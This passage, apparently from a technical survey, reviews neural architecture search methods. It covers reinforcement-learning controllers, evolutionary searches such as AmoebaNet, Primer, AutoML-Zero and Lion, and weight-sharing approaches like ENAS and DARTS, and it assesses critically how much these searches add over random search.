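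The resulting networks, called NASNets, set records in 2017 that later systems have passed. The largest classified ImageNet pictures correctly 82.7% of the time, and the right class was among its top five predictions 96.2% of the time. The best published hand-designed network reached about 81.5%. An unpublished one, SENet, matched the 82.7% but needed 42.3 billion multiply-and-add operations per picture, against 23.8 billion for NASNet. A small version for mobile devices scored 74.0%, about three points above the best hand-designed network that used a similar amount of computation.

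Some of this success came from outside the search. Zoph and colleagues invented a training technique, ScheduledDropPath, which switches off random paths through the cells more often as training proceeds, and they report that it significantly improved accuracy on both datasets. They also ran a random search over the same cells. After 20 epochs of training, the best network from reinforcement learning was more than one percentage point more accurate than the best from random search. The gap was smaller than in the 2016 work, and Zoph and colleagues took this as a sign that they had designed the search space well enough for random search to do reasonably well. If so, the people who chose the 13 operations and the rules for joining them deserve part of the credit.

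### Learning the value of each layer

Another branch of reinforcement learning estimates how good each action is and uses those estimates to choose. *Designing Neural Network Architectures using Reinforcement Learning* (Baker, Gupta and colleagues, 2016) applies one such method, Q-learning, in a system called MetaQNN. The system keeps a table of the estimated accuracy from adding each possible layer at each point in a design. After a network finishes training, MetaQNN moves the entries for that network's layers slightly towards the accuracy the network achieved.

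MetaQNN built its first 1,500 networks at random. Over the next 1,200, it increasingly picked the layer with the highest estimate, until it chose at random only a tenth of the time. Each search took eight to ten days on 10 GPUs. The best network had a 6.92% error on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.25% for hand-designed networks with the same simple layer types. Networks with skip connections, which MetaQNN could not propose, had already reached 4.62%. According to *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Zhong and colleagues later used Q-learning to design cells.

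### Why the method lost ground

Reinforcement learning is most useful when an action changes the situation for the next one, as a move does in a board game. Elsken and colleagues point out that designing an architecture is different, because the controller gets no response until the whole design is complete. They prefer to treat the full design as a single action, which reduces the task to a much simpler problem of choosing among options with unknown payoffs. In some later systems, the situation did change between actions. Cai and colleagues had a controller edit a partly trained network by widening or adding layers in ways that at first left its predictions unchanged, which avoided retraining from scratch.

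White and colleagues write that reinforcement learning faded from architecture search because evolution and Bayesian optimisation beat it in direct comparisons. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) reports one such comparison, in which evolution reached good designs sooner and ended at similar accuracy. ENAS, a 2018 system, kept the controller but reduced the computation needed by letting candidates share weights. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) found that random search with early stopping did at least as well as ENAS on both CIFAR-10 and the Penn Treebank, which made it hard to justify training a controller.

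The cell stayed in use longer than the controller. In 2022, White and colleagues called cell-based spaces perhaps the most popular type in architecture search, but also listed criticisms. The fixed outer skeleton makes highly novel designs hard to find, and nobody is sure how much arbitrary decisions matter, such as the number of blocks or the split between normal and reduction cells. In one widely used cell space, the designs differ so little in accuracy that a sophisticated search can find only a slightly better one than a random pick would.

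REINFORCE remained in use where scoring a candidate took little computation. In *Understanding and Accelerating Neural Architecture Search with Training-Free and Theory-Grounded Metrics* (2021), a REINFORCE search took 1.1 GPU days. Replacing the training runs with scores calculated from untrained networks cut this to 0.15 GPU days, or under four hours on one GPU.

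## How does evolutionary search design networks and learning algorithms?

Evolutionary search improves a set of candidates, called the population, without training a controller or fitting a surrogate. Selection picks candidates with good scores as parents. Mutation makes a small random change to a copy of a parent, such as replacing one layer with another. Crossover, which many systems leave out, builds a child from parts of two parents. Because the changes are random, the population improves only through selection.

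### NEAT and the trouble with crossover

Crossover is difficult for networks because two networks can do the same job with their parts in a different order. Suppose each parent has three units, one each for a borrower's income, debts and age. The first parent has them in that order and the second has them in reverse. A child that takes its first two units from the first parent and its last from the second has two income units and none for age. Miikkulainen (2026), in *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search*, calls these orderings competing conventions.

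NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, uses serial numbers to combine networks with different structures. It starts with very small networks, and mutations add connections and units or change weights. Each new connection gets a number that its descendants keep. Crossover lines up the parents' connections by number, so the child inherits each matching connection once. NEAT also groups similar networks into species. Networks compete mainly within their own species, which gives a new structure time to improve before it competes with established ones.

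NEAT works in generations, and every network in one generation must finish its evaluation before the next begins. On a cluster, machines evaluating small, fast networks sit idle while the others finish. Later systems mostly start evaluating a new candidate as soon as a machine is free. They also usually evolve only the network's design and leave its weights to ordinary training.

### Ageing evolution

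Real and colleagues dropped crossover altogether when they evolved image classifiers in 2018. They searched the space of cells that Zoph and colleagues had designed for reinforcement learning, starting with 100 random designs. Each round then had four steps:

1. Draw 25 members of the population at random and make the most accurate one the parent.
2. Copy the parent's design and change one operation in a cell or the source of one input. In 5% of rounds, leave the copy unchanged.
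3. Train the child from scratch and measure its validation accuracy.
4. Add the child to the population and remove the oldest member, whatever its score.

The last step gives ageing evolution its name (it is also called regularised evolution). An invented population of five, with three draws per round, shows its effect:

| Member, oldest first | Measured accuracy | Average if trained many times |
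|---|---|---|
| A | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| B | 88.0% | 88.2% |
| C | 89.1% | 89.0% |
| D | 90.0% | 89.8% |
| E | 88.6% | 88.9% |

The search can use only the measured accuracies. It samples networks B, D and E, copies D, and replaces a 3×3 filter in the copy with a 5×5 one. The resulting network, F, reaches 90.2% accuracy. The search then adds F to the population and removes A, even though A has the highest score.

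Standard tournament selection would have removed B, the worst of the three sampled. A would have stayed and won every sample that included it until a rival scored above 91%. A sample of three from the five members includes A about 49% of the time, since the same member can be drawn more than once. A mediocre design with one lucky training run would therefore have produced about half of the new candidates. Under ageing evolution, A's design can survive only through its children, and each child is trained from scratch. An unchanged copy of A would probably score about 88.5% and lose its next contest.

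Real and colleagues tested ageing against standard tournament selection in five small-scale settings with different datasets and search spaces. Ageing gave significantly higher accuracy in all but one, a test on ImageNet pictures with extremely short runs. They also built a toy problem with no neural networks, in which the only difficulty was a noisy score, and ageing did better there as the problem grew larger. This fits their explanation about lucky scores, though they call the evidence circumstantial.

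### Evolution, reinforcement learning and random search in one space

Comparing published searches is difficult because most use different search spaces and training code. Real and colleagues ran all three methods on the same search space, with the same code for building, training and testing networks. They first tuned each learning method separately, trying five configurations for evolution and eight learning rates for the reinforcement-learning controller, which Zoph and colleagues had already tuned. They then ran each method five times on CIFAR-10. Each run trained 20,000 small networks for 25 epochs each and used 450 GPUs for about seven days, so the 15 runs would total roughly 47,000 GPU days.

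Evolution reached half of the final accuracy in roughly half the time reinforcement learning took. By the end the two were about equally accurate, and both beat random search. The evolved networks needed less computation per picture than those from reinforcement learning. Real and colleagues suspect this was a side effect of running without generations, since a network that trains quickly can become a parent sooner. Miikkulainen also reports a bias towards faster candidates in such searches.

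The best evolved design, AmoebaNet-A, had a 3.34% test error on CIFAR-10 with 3.2 million weights, against 3.41% for a NASNet with 3.3 million, a difference about the size of the margin of error. On ImageNet, AmoebaNet-A reached 82.8% accuracy and a NASNet of similar size reached 82.7%. The record of 83.9% came from a version of AmoebaNet-A that people enlarged to 469 million weights, more than five times as many as the 82.8% model. So in this search space, evolution mainly saved time and effort. It was also simpler to run, because it had only two settings to tune and no controller.

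People could also learn from the search history. To make AmoebaNet-D, the team looked at which mutations were still raising accuracy late in a run and applied more of them by hand. AmoebaNet-D won a Stanford competition for the lowest cost of training to a set accuracy on ImageNet. It cost $49.30 to train, 16% less than the runner-up.

### Evolving a language model

Most networks in the space of cells are workable, so a clever search adds little. In *Primer*, David So and colleagues (2021) gave evolution far more freedom with the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Each candidate was a program built from basic operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. When they generated random programs as long as the Transformer's, 78% broke down numerically within five minutes of training. They therefore filled the starting population with copies of the Transformer,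 as the Evolved Transformer search had done in 2019.

Each candidate's score was its perplexity after a fixed amount of computation, nominally 24 hours on one TPU, Google's machine-learning chip. A change that slowed down every training step could therefore still improve the score if the model needed many fewer steps. So and colleagues stopped candidates that fell in the worse half at a series of checkpoints, and they used seven hours of training as a stand-in for 24. This cut the average training time to 1.1 hours for each of about 25,000 candidates. They then retrained the best 100 to pick a winner.

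Most of Primer's gain comes from two changes. The Transformer uses a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and Primer squares the result. Primer also adds a small filter to the attention mechanism, which lets each word draw information from other words. The filter blends each position's values with those of the two positions before it. So and colleagues recommend adding just these two changes to an ordinary Transformer. They tested the other changes one by one and found that some helped only in certain cases, one generally hurt performance, and some, such as multiplying certain values by −1.12, had no effect.

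With 537 million weights, Primer matched the final quality of T5, an earlier Google model, using 4.2 times less computation. It needed half as much computation as a Transformer that already had other known improvements, which is the fairer measure of what the search added. According to So and colleagues, training the older model for longer than necessary can inflate such ratios because its progress flattens out, so they copied T5's published training schedule. A Primer model with 1.9 billion weights matched a standard Transformer on 27 language tasks with a third of the computation. On fill-in-the-blank training, which uses a different kind of Transformer, Primer was no better than the improved Transformer.

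### AutoML-Zero: starting from an empty program

Primer evolved the network but not the training method. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to evolve everything at once, including the way the model learns. They used the same ageing evolution as AmoebaNet, starting from a population of empty programs. Each program had three functions and a small memory for numbers, vectors and matrices.

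| Function | When it runs | What one evolved program did in it |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Once, before training | Filled two layers of weights with small random numbers and set a learning rate |
| Predict | On every example, without the correct answer | Passed the example through both layers |
| Learn | After each training example, with the correct answer | Measured the error and adjusted both layers |

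The evaluator ran Setup, then alternated Predict and Learn over the training examples, and finally ran Predict alone on the validation examples. The programs could use 65 operations typically taught by the end of high school, such as sines, averages and products of vectors. The list excluded derivatives and every machine-learning concept by design. A mutation could insert or remove one instruction, replace all the instructions in one function with random ones, or change one argument, such as a constant or the place where an instruction stores its result.

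Good programs are extremely rare in this search space. Even when Real and colleagues fixed the length of each function and allowed only the necessary operations, about one random program in ten million did as well as a hand-written method at fitting a straight-line relationship. Evolution found such programs five times as often as random search, and its advantage grew on harder problems. To test enough candidates, the team used tiny tasks and skipped any program whose predictions matched those of an earlier one, which let one processor core handle 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second.

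The program in the table came from an experiment in which a hidden two-layer network supplied the correct answers. When the search used a single task, evolution simply copied that network's weights into the program as constants. With 100 tasks, each needing different weights, the program had to learn. For input $x$ and correct answer $y$, the evolved code amounts to

$$h = \max(0, Mx), \qquad \hat{y} = u \cdot h, \qquad e = \eta\,(y - \hat{y})$$

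$$M \leftarrow M + e\,(s \odot u)\,x^{\top}, \qquad u \leftarrow u + e\,s$$

Here $M$ and $u$ are the two layers of weights, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $s$ is 1 for each unit that is switched on and 0 for the rest. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The update to $M$ exactly matches that of backpropagation, the standard method of tracing an error back through a network's layers. The update to $u$ is only approximate, because the exact rule has $h$ in place of $s$. Real and colleagues restricted the operations in this experiment to those that a two-layer network needs, which made the rediscovery easier.

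They removed that restriction in the next experiment, where programs learned to distinguish between two CIFAR-10 classes, such as two kinds of animal. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a hand-designed two-layer network. The best program reached 84.06% accuracy on test images, compared with 82.22% for the two-layer network and 77.65% for logistic regression. The team had tuned both baselines with as much computation as the evolved program received. The best program also beat the two-layer network on three other image collections. It added noise to its inputs, scaled its weight changes to a fixed length and made predictions with the sum of its past weights, all of which resemble known techniques.

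Evolution also adapted programs to the training conditions. Of 30 searches that started from the two-layer network and used only 80 training examples, eight produced programs that added noise inside the network, a known defence against overfitting. None of 30 searches with 800 examples did so. When training had to be short, all 30 searches produced programs that lowered the learning rate over time, compared with three of 30 when training was longer.

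People still made many of the choices. They wrote the three-function frame and the training loop, chose the operations and tasks, and fed in examples one at a time, which ruled out techniques that work on batches. The language could not express convolution, and it had no loops, so evolution would have had to discover each layer of a deep network separately. The two-layer network used for comparison was a weak baseline by 2020. People also had to work out what the evolved code did. Sometimes an expression like $v \cdot v$ happened to equal a good learning rate on the search tasks, and somebody had to notice this and replace the expression with a setting that users could tune.

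### Lion, an optimiser found by program search

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) narrowed the target to one part of the learning program, the optimiser. The optimiser is the rule that turns a gradient, the direction in which each weight should move, into a change of weights. The usual choice is AdamW. For every weight, it keeps a running average of past gradients (called momentum) and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. It also shrinks all weights slightly at each step, which is called weight decay.

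The search started with 1,000 copies of AdamW and mutated them using 45 mathematical functions. Random search had failed here too, as the best of more than two million random programs was much worse than AdamW. Each evolutionary run produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but about nine in ten were equivalent to earlier ones, so only 20,000 to 30,000 needed testing. The search used about 3,000 TPU days, including repeats and a restart from the best result.

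Each test took up to 20 minutes on one chip, while the intended uses were more than 10,000 times larger. In many runs, programs eventually kept improving on the small tasks while getting worse on a larger one, a problem Chen and colleagues call meta-overfitting. To address it, they tested programs on a task ten times larger, then tested those that beat the baseline on one 100 times larger.

The surviving program still contained clutter, including an arcsine that people could delete without any loss of quality. It also divided a number by the square root of its own square, which leaves only the number's sign. After this manual tidying, the result was Lion (short for EvoLved Sign Momentum):

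$$u_t = \text{sign}\big(\beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t\big)$$

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,(u_t + \lambda w_{t-1}), \qquad m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the current gradient, $m_t$ the momentum, $w_t$ the weight, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay. By default $\beta_1$ is 0.9 and $\beta_2$ is 0.99. Suppose a weight has a momentum of 0.02 and its new gradient is −0.1. The blend is 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008, which is positive, so, ignoring weight decay, the weight goes down by $\eta$. A gradient of −0.3 would make the blend −0.012, and the weight would go up by the same amount. Because every weight moves by a full step each time, Lion needs a smaller learning rate and stronger weight decay than AdamW. Lion stores one running average per weight, while AdamW stores two. In one case this cut the number of chips needed from 16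 to 8.

In the original tests, Lion raised the ImageNet accuracy of one Transformer-based classifier from 75.48% to 77.44%. With heavy data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), the gain on the same model shrank to 0.65 points, and on ResNet-50 it was only 0.11. On small language datasets, Lion reduced computation by up to half. But on a collection of 1.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), Chen and colleagues saw no difference in perplexity between Lion and Adafactor, an optimizer similar to Adam that uses less memory, though Lion did somewhat better on downstream tasks.

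Later tests by other teams mostly support that last, less favourable result. *No Train No Gain* (2023) reports numerical failures when Lion simply replaced the usual optimiser in one language model, and poor or unstable training in another until the researchers adjusted it. Zhao, Morwani and colleagues (2024) compared five optimisers, including Lion and Adam, in *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Autoregressive Language Models* and found no clear winner. *Adam-mini* (2024) reports that Lion did worse than AdamW on two small models and was hard to tune, though that paper promotes a rival optimiser. Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025) compared three optimisers in *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* and found that Lion used the fewest GPU hours, while AdamW gave the best results on downstream tests.

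Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) made the most careful comparison in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuning 11 optimisers separately on models of up to 1.2 billion weights. Optimisers that adjust each weight individually, as Lion does, were on average less than 1.2 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Many claims of a twofold speedup came from weak baselines. Tuning only the learning rate in one widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast. Lion's best weight decay was about 0.6, against 0.1 for AdamW, so a test that uses the same value for both is unfair to one of them.

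The faster optimisers in that study, such as Muon and SOAP, were designed by people and treat a layer's weights as a matrix. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) retuned five optimisers at every batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates. SOAP was best at small and medium batches, and Shampoo, another matrix method, at the largest, so Lion never came first. Chen and colleagues had acknowledged that their search space lacked the functions needed to build advanced methods like Shampoo.

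Google put Lion into production in its system for predicting clicks on search advertisements. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate evolutionary search in which the idea of using only the sign also appeared. But AdamW is still the dominant optimiser for large language models, according to *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026).

### Evolving settings during training, and mixing finished models

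Population-based training applies evolution within a single round of training. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg and colleagues (2017) train a group of networks in parallel with different hyperparameters. At intervals, a poorly performing network copies the weights and settings of a better one, then changes the settings slightly at random. Suppose four copies of the bank's network start with learning rates of 0.1, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.003. After ten epochs, the 0.03 network leads and the 0.003 network is last. The last network copies the leader's weights and learning rate, changes the rate to, say, 0.024, and continues training from epoch ten.

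The whole search takes about as long as one training run if the bank has enough machines. It also produces settings that change during training, while most other methods pick fixed values. However, it favors changes that improve the score immediately. Lowering the learning rate often does this, but good hand-made schedules keep the rate high for much of the training. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) explains that population-based training can therefore perform worse than a well-tuned manual schedule.

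Evolutionary search can also combine models that are already trained. Developers often merge language models that share an architecture by averaging their weights, which may combine, for example, one model's skill in mathematics with another's in Japanese. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba and colleagues (2024) evolve the merging recipe in two ways, which can be used together. The first sets the mixing proportions separately for each layer, so layer five might be 70% mathematics model and layer six only 20%. The second leaves the weights unchanged and evolves the path through the layers, which might run through ten layers of one model and then switch to the other.

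Testing a recipe only requires running the merged model on sample questions, without further training. If the search covers only mixing proportions, evolution may not be the most efficient choice. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which Bayesian optimisation found recipes of competitive quality with far fewer tests.

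## How was architecture search made cheap, and how much did the search itself add?

The reinforcement-learning and evolutionary searches needed thousands of GPU days because they trained almost every candidate from scratch and discarded its weights after scoring it. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, which kept the weights and reused them in later candidates. Each ENAS search took under 16 hours on one GPU, less than a thousandth of the GPU time that NASNet had needed.

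### One set of weights for every candidate

We can treat all the candidates in a search space as parts of one large network. Dong and Yang's small space has six connections with five possible operations for each, which gives 15,625 designs but only 30 pairings of a connection with an operation. If each pairing has one set of weights, at most 30 sets cover every design. For example, all candidates with a 3×3 filter on the second connection use the same weights for that filter.

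ENAS kept a controller like Zoph and Le's and alternated between two phases:

1. With the controller fixed, draw a design for each batch of training data and update only the weights that this design uses. Continue until the search has gone through the training set once.
2. With the shared weights fixed, draw designs, score each one on a batch of validation data, and use REINFORCE to adjust the controller. This phase typically lasted 2,000 steps.

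At the end of the search, the controller sampled several designs. The system scored them with the shared weights and trained only the best one from scratch. On CIFAR-10, ENAS found a cell with a 3.54% test error in 11.5 hours, compared with 3.41% for NASNet. On the Penn Treebank, its recurrent cell reached a perplexity of 55.8, compared with 62.4 for Zoph and Le's. Most of that improvement probably came from better training, since an LSTM, a standard hand-designed cell, had already reached 57.3 with similar techniques.

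*Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) describes two drawbacks of sharing weights between designs. The procedure is not guaranteed to settle on a solution, and no single design can perform at its best, because its weights must also suit all the others. A good design that needs unusual weights will therefore look poor during the search. As with other quick estimates, the results are useful if they rank designs in the same order as full training would.

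### DARTS: mixing the options

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the controller as well. A choice from a list has no slope for a search to follow, but a mixing proportion does. DARTS therefore runs all the operations on a connection at once, adds up their outputs in adjustable proportions, and trains the proportions by gradient descent. For an input $x$ and a list of operations $\mathcal{O}$, the mixed output is

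$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} p_o\, o(x), \qquad p_o = \frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o' \in \mathcal{O}} e^{\alpha_{o'}}}$$

Each operation has one adjustable number, $\alpha_o$. The formula on the right, known as softmax, turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Suppose a connection has three operations with values 1, 0 and −1, and that for one point in a picture they output 4, 2 and −2:

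| Operation | $\alpha$ | $e^{\alpha}$ | Share | Output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 filter | 1 | 2.718 | 0.665 | 4 | 2.66 |
| Pooling | 0 | 1 | 0.245 | 2 | 0.49 |
| Skip connection | −1 | 0.368 | 0.090 | −2 | −0.18 |
| Mixture | | | 1 | | 2.97 |

The full procedure for an image network has five steps:

1. Set every $\alpha$ to zero, so that all eight operations on a connection start with an equal share. One of the eight is "zero", which means no connection.
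2. Take a batch from the half of the data reserved for validation, and adjust the $\alpha$ values to lower the loss on it.
3. Take a batch from the other half, and adjust the network's weights. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 50 epochs.
4. At each point in the cell where connections meet, keep the two incoming connections whose best operation has the largest share, and keep only that operation on each. "Zero" doesn't count here.
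5. Stack copies of the finished cell into a larger network and train it from scratch.

Step 2 takes a shortcut through the two-level problem from Section 1. Instead of a complete training run after every change to $\alpha$, DARTS looks one training step ahead and follows the slope

$$\nabla_\alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\big(w - \xi \nabla_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha),\ \alpha\big)$$

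where $\xi$ is the size of the imagined step. Setting $\xi$ to zero ignores the effect of $\alpha$ on the weights altogether. With the look-ahead, the CIFAR-10 error was 2.76% after four GPU days of search, and without it 3.00% after 1.5. Those figures cover four repeats of the search but leave out a further GPU day to pick the best of the four cells. Liu and colleagues also tried fitting $\alpha$ and the weights on the same data. One version of this gave a 4.16% error, worse than the 3.29% from picking the best of 24 random designs.

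Step 4 is the weak point because it changes the output that the later layers had adapted to. In the example, dropping pooling and the skip connection removes about a third of the mixture and raises the output from 2.97 to 4. Step 4 discards more when the values are close. With values of 0.1, 0 and −0.1, the shares are 0.367, 0.332 and 0.301, so keeping only the top operation removes 63% of the mixture. Training the final network from scratch gives it suitable weights but can't correct the choice of operation, and DARTS never tested how well the filter would do alone.

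### Why skip connections took over

A skip connection has no weights to train, so it is the more useful option early in the search, when the filters' weights are still nearly random, and its share grows. As the filters' shares shrink, their weights receive smaller updates, so the filters improve more slowly and lose more share. Skip connections also make the large mixed network easier to train, which lowers the loss during the search but doesn't help a final network made up mostly of skip connections.

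On Dong and Yang's benchmark, DARTS ended with a skip connection in all six positions. That design classifies 54.30% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 94.37% for the best design in the search space.

In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019), Arber Zela and colleagues found that the failures tended to occur when the validation loss curved steeply around the final $\alpha$ values, so that rounding the mixture to a single choice badly hurt performance. They proposed stopping the search when the curvature rises quickly, or regularising the weights more strongly. *Progressive Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) addresses a second mismatch. DARTS has to hold every operation in memory, so it searches with eight cells and then builds a network of 20. The progressive version discards the weakest operations in stages and uses the freed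 memory to add cells, until the search network is nearly as deep as the final one. It also limits the number of skip connections in a cell, usually to two. This limit works, but it is a human-written rule about what a good cell looks like. In 2021 Ruochen Wang and colleagues stopped using the shares to make the final choice. They removed each operation in turn and kept the one whose removal reduced accuracy most.

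### Scoring networks that nobody has trained

Zero-cost proxies go further and score a candidate in seconds, before any training, usually from one batch of data. *Neural Architecture Search without Training* describes one based on ReLU units, which are either on or off for a given picture. Writing 1 for on and 0 for off gives each picture a binary code. If two pictures have the same code, the untrained network processes them in the same way and may be hard to train to distinguish them.

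The score starts from a table that records, for each pair of pictures, how many units agree. Take a network with four units and two pictures. If the codes are 1011 and 1001, three units agree, and the score is the logarithm of the table's determinant:

$$\log \det \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \log 7 \approx 1.95$$

The second network's codes agree in only one unit, so its determinant is 15 and its score is 2.71, which ranks it higher. A real calculation uses a batch of, for example, 128 pictures and far more units.

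Proxies like this correlated with accuracy on the networks people tested, but they can fail elsewhere. King and Leleu (2026), in *LLM-Guided Neural Architecture Search for Robust Co-Design of Physical Neural Networks*, checked 13 of them on simulated optical hardware, which calculates with light and suffers from errors in the light's phase and crosstalk between neighbouring parts. They drew 200 designs at random from Dong and Yang's space. Without noise, most of the proxies ranked the designs in broadly the right order. Under worst-case noise, nearly all correlated negatively with accuracy, so a search that relied on them would tend to choose the worse designs. The proxies give convolutional networks high scores, but the noise damages those networks most because a convolution reuses the same faulty weights across the whole picture.

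They also ran complete searches on MNIST, an easy collection of handwritten digits. A system guided by a proxy called SynFlow averaged between 19% and 89% accuracy under the noise, depending on which language model proposed its designs. King and Leleu's own system, which trained every candidate and scored it with noise included, reached 92% to 97%. It still reached about 93% without a language model, so the scoring method seems to have mattered more than the language model's proposals. However, the hardware was simulated. They also report the correlations only for no noise and for the worst case, so the proxies may work better under the milder noise they call realistic.

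### How much energy did the expensive searches use?

Search methods that used less computing also seemed to address concerns about carbon emissions. In 2019 Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated that the search for the Evolved Transformer had caused 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, about five times the lifetime emissions of an average American car, including its fuel. The estimate was widely repeated, and many later accounts presented it as the emissions from training one AI model.

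David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, recalculated the figure in 2021 and got 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. Strubell's team had assumed that the search trained full-size models, when it had used small stand-ins, which inflated the estimate about nineteenfold. They had also assumed average American data centres and ordinary graphics processors, which inflated it by a further factor of nearly five. Google had an interest in a low number, but its researchers had the records and included David So, who had led the search, so 3.2 tonnes is the better figure for that search. It doesn't cover other searches, some of which trained far more networks.

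### How well does random search do?

The early papers compared their searches with very few random designs. Pham and colleagues trained a single random recurrent cell, which had a poor perplexity of 81.2 on the Penn Treebank (lower is better). Liu and colleagues picked the best of eight random cells and got 59.4.

Li and Talwalkar tested two versions of random search with a computing budget close to that of DARTS. The first used a form of successive halving that kept the best quarter of candidates in each round and stopped training the rest. It evaluated more than 300 designs on the Penn Treebank and 700 on CIFAR-10. The second was in effect ENAS without the controller. It trained shared weights with a random design for every batch, used those weights to score thousands of random designs, and trained the best from scratch.

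| Method | Penn Treebank, test perplexity | CIFAR-10, average test error |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 or 24 random designs (Liu and colleagues) | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |

A fairer budget therefore closed most of the gap between random search and DARTS, and shared weights closed nearly all the rest. This suggests that the useful part of these systems was their fast scoring of designs. Li and Talwalkar estimated that assessing one CIFAR-10 design took roughly four GPU hours with separate training, 19 minutes with early stopping and 48 seconds with shared weights.

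Luck could easily explain the remaining differences. When they repeated random search with shared weights using new random seeds, the Penn Treebank result worsened to 56.5, and error in six runs on CIFAR-10 ranged from 2.85% to 3.00%. Short training runs also ranked designs unreliably. Of four cells that DARTS found, the one ranked first after 100 epochs was last after 600, and the one that finished first had been third. On CIFAR-10 they also chose between designs by test-set error, both for random search with shared weights and for their rerun of DARTS, so those figures are slightly optimistic.

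They looked at 12 papers from major conferences that introduced new search methods. Six released their search code, but none released the random seeds needed to repeat the search exactly.

### Does the search beat an average design?

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) set an easier test in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*. Their random policy drew one design and trained it, without any selection, so its average result is that of a typical design in the search space. They ran each method ten times with different seeds and trained every chosen design for the same number of epochs. NAO, the third method in their main comparison, trains a network to predict a design's accuracy and uses those predictions to guide its search.

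| Method | Penn Treebank, validation perplexity | CIFAR-10, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS | 59.88 | 96.79% |
| DARTS | 60.61 | 96.62% |
| NAO | 61.99 | 96.86% |
| One random design | 60.13 | 96.44% |

On the Penn Treebank, no search method was clearly better than random sampling, and NAO was significantly worse. On CIFAR-10, ENAS and NAO had small but statistically significant leads in Yu and colleagues' own tests, which contradicts their conclusion that no method significantly outperforms random sampling on either task. NAO's lead of 0.42 percentage points would remove about one error in eight.

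The margins may have been narrow because people had built the search spaces so well that nearly every design in them was good, or because the search methods were poor. To tell which, Yu and colleagues shrank the recurrent space to 32 designs and trained each one ten times, which took about 5,000 GPU hours. They then compared the true ranking with the ranking from shared weights using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if they agree on half. It was −0.004, so the shared weights ordered pairs of designs no better than chance. In a small image space τ was 0.195, so the shared weights ordered about 60% of pairs correctly. When the researchers trained the candidates in that space separately, the search did beat random sampling by a significant margin.

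Other evidence on shared weights is more favourable. In 2018, Gabriel Bender and colleagues reported a strong correlation on CIFAR-10 between candidates' accuracy with shared weights and their accuracy when trained separately. Their training method randomly switched off parts of the large network. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) found that shared weights could improve random search, but inconsistently. In one setting, a search using shared weights had only a 61% chance of beating plain random search given the same time. How the large network is trained seems to matter a great deal, and users can't easily check its ranking of the candidates without training them separately.

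### Training tricks and hand-made spaces

In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019), Antoine Yang and colleagues compared eight search methods on five image datasets. The methods used different spaces and training recipes, so raw accuracy would have said little about the searching. They measured each method's improvement over the average random design from its own space, trained in the same way:

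$$\text{RI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{search}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{random}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{random}}}$$

Yu and colleagues' figures for NAO give an improvement of 0.44% under this formula. Many of the eight methods struggled to beat their random average significantly.

Yang and colleagues then analyzed the DARTS search space and found that the training recipe had the largest effect on reported accuracy. Randomly chosen designs scored so similarly that changing the random seed could change their ranking. The layout that people had fixed in advance mattered more than the operations the search picked. Rankings also changed between networks of eight cells, the depth DARTS uses for searching, and 20 cells, the depth of its final network.

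The original papers show how much training methods can affect a network's error. Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training picture, lowered the error of the ENAS network from 3.54% to 2.89% and that of NASNet from 3.41% to 2.65%. Both reductions are larger than the 0.53 points by which DARTS beat its own random baseline. Shake-Shake, a hand-designed network, reached 2.56% with Cutout, although it had about eight times as many weights as the NASNet.

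### What the lookup tables made checkable

Repeating a search many times was too expensive for most laboratories until other researchers trained all the candidates in advance. In 2019 Chris Ying and colleagues published NAS-Bench-101, which holds the CIFAR-10 results of 423,624 cells. They trained each cell three times at each of four training lengths, which took about five million runs. Dong and Yang's NAS-Bench-201 later covered fewer designs but used three image datasets.

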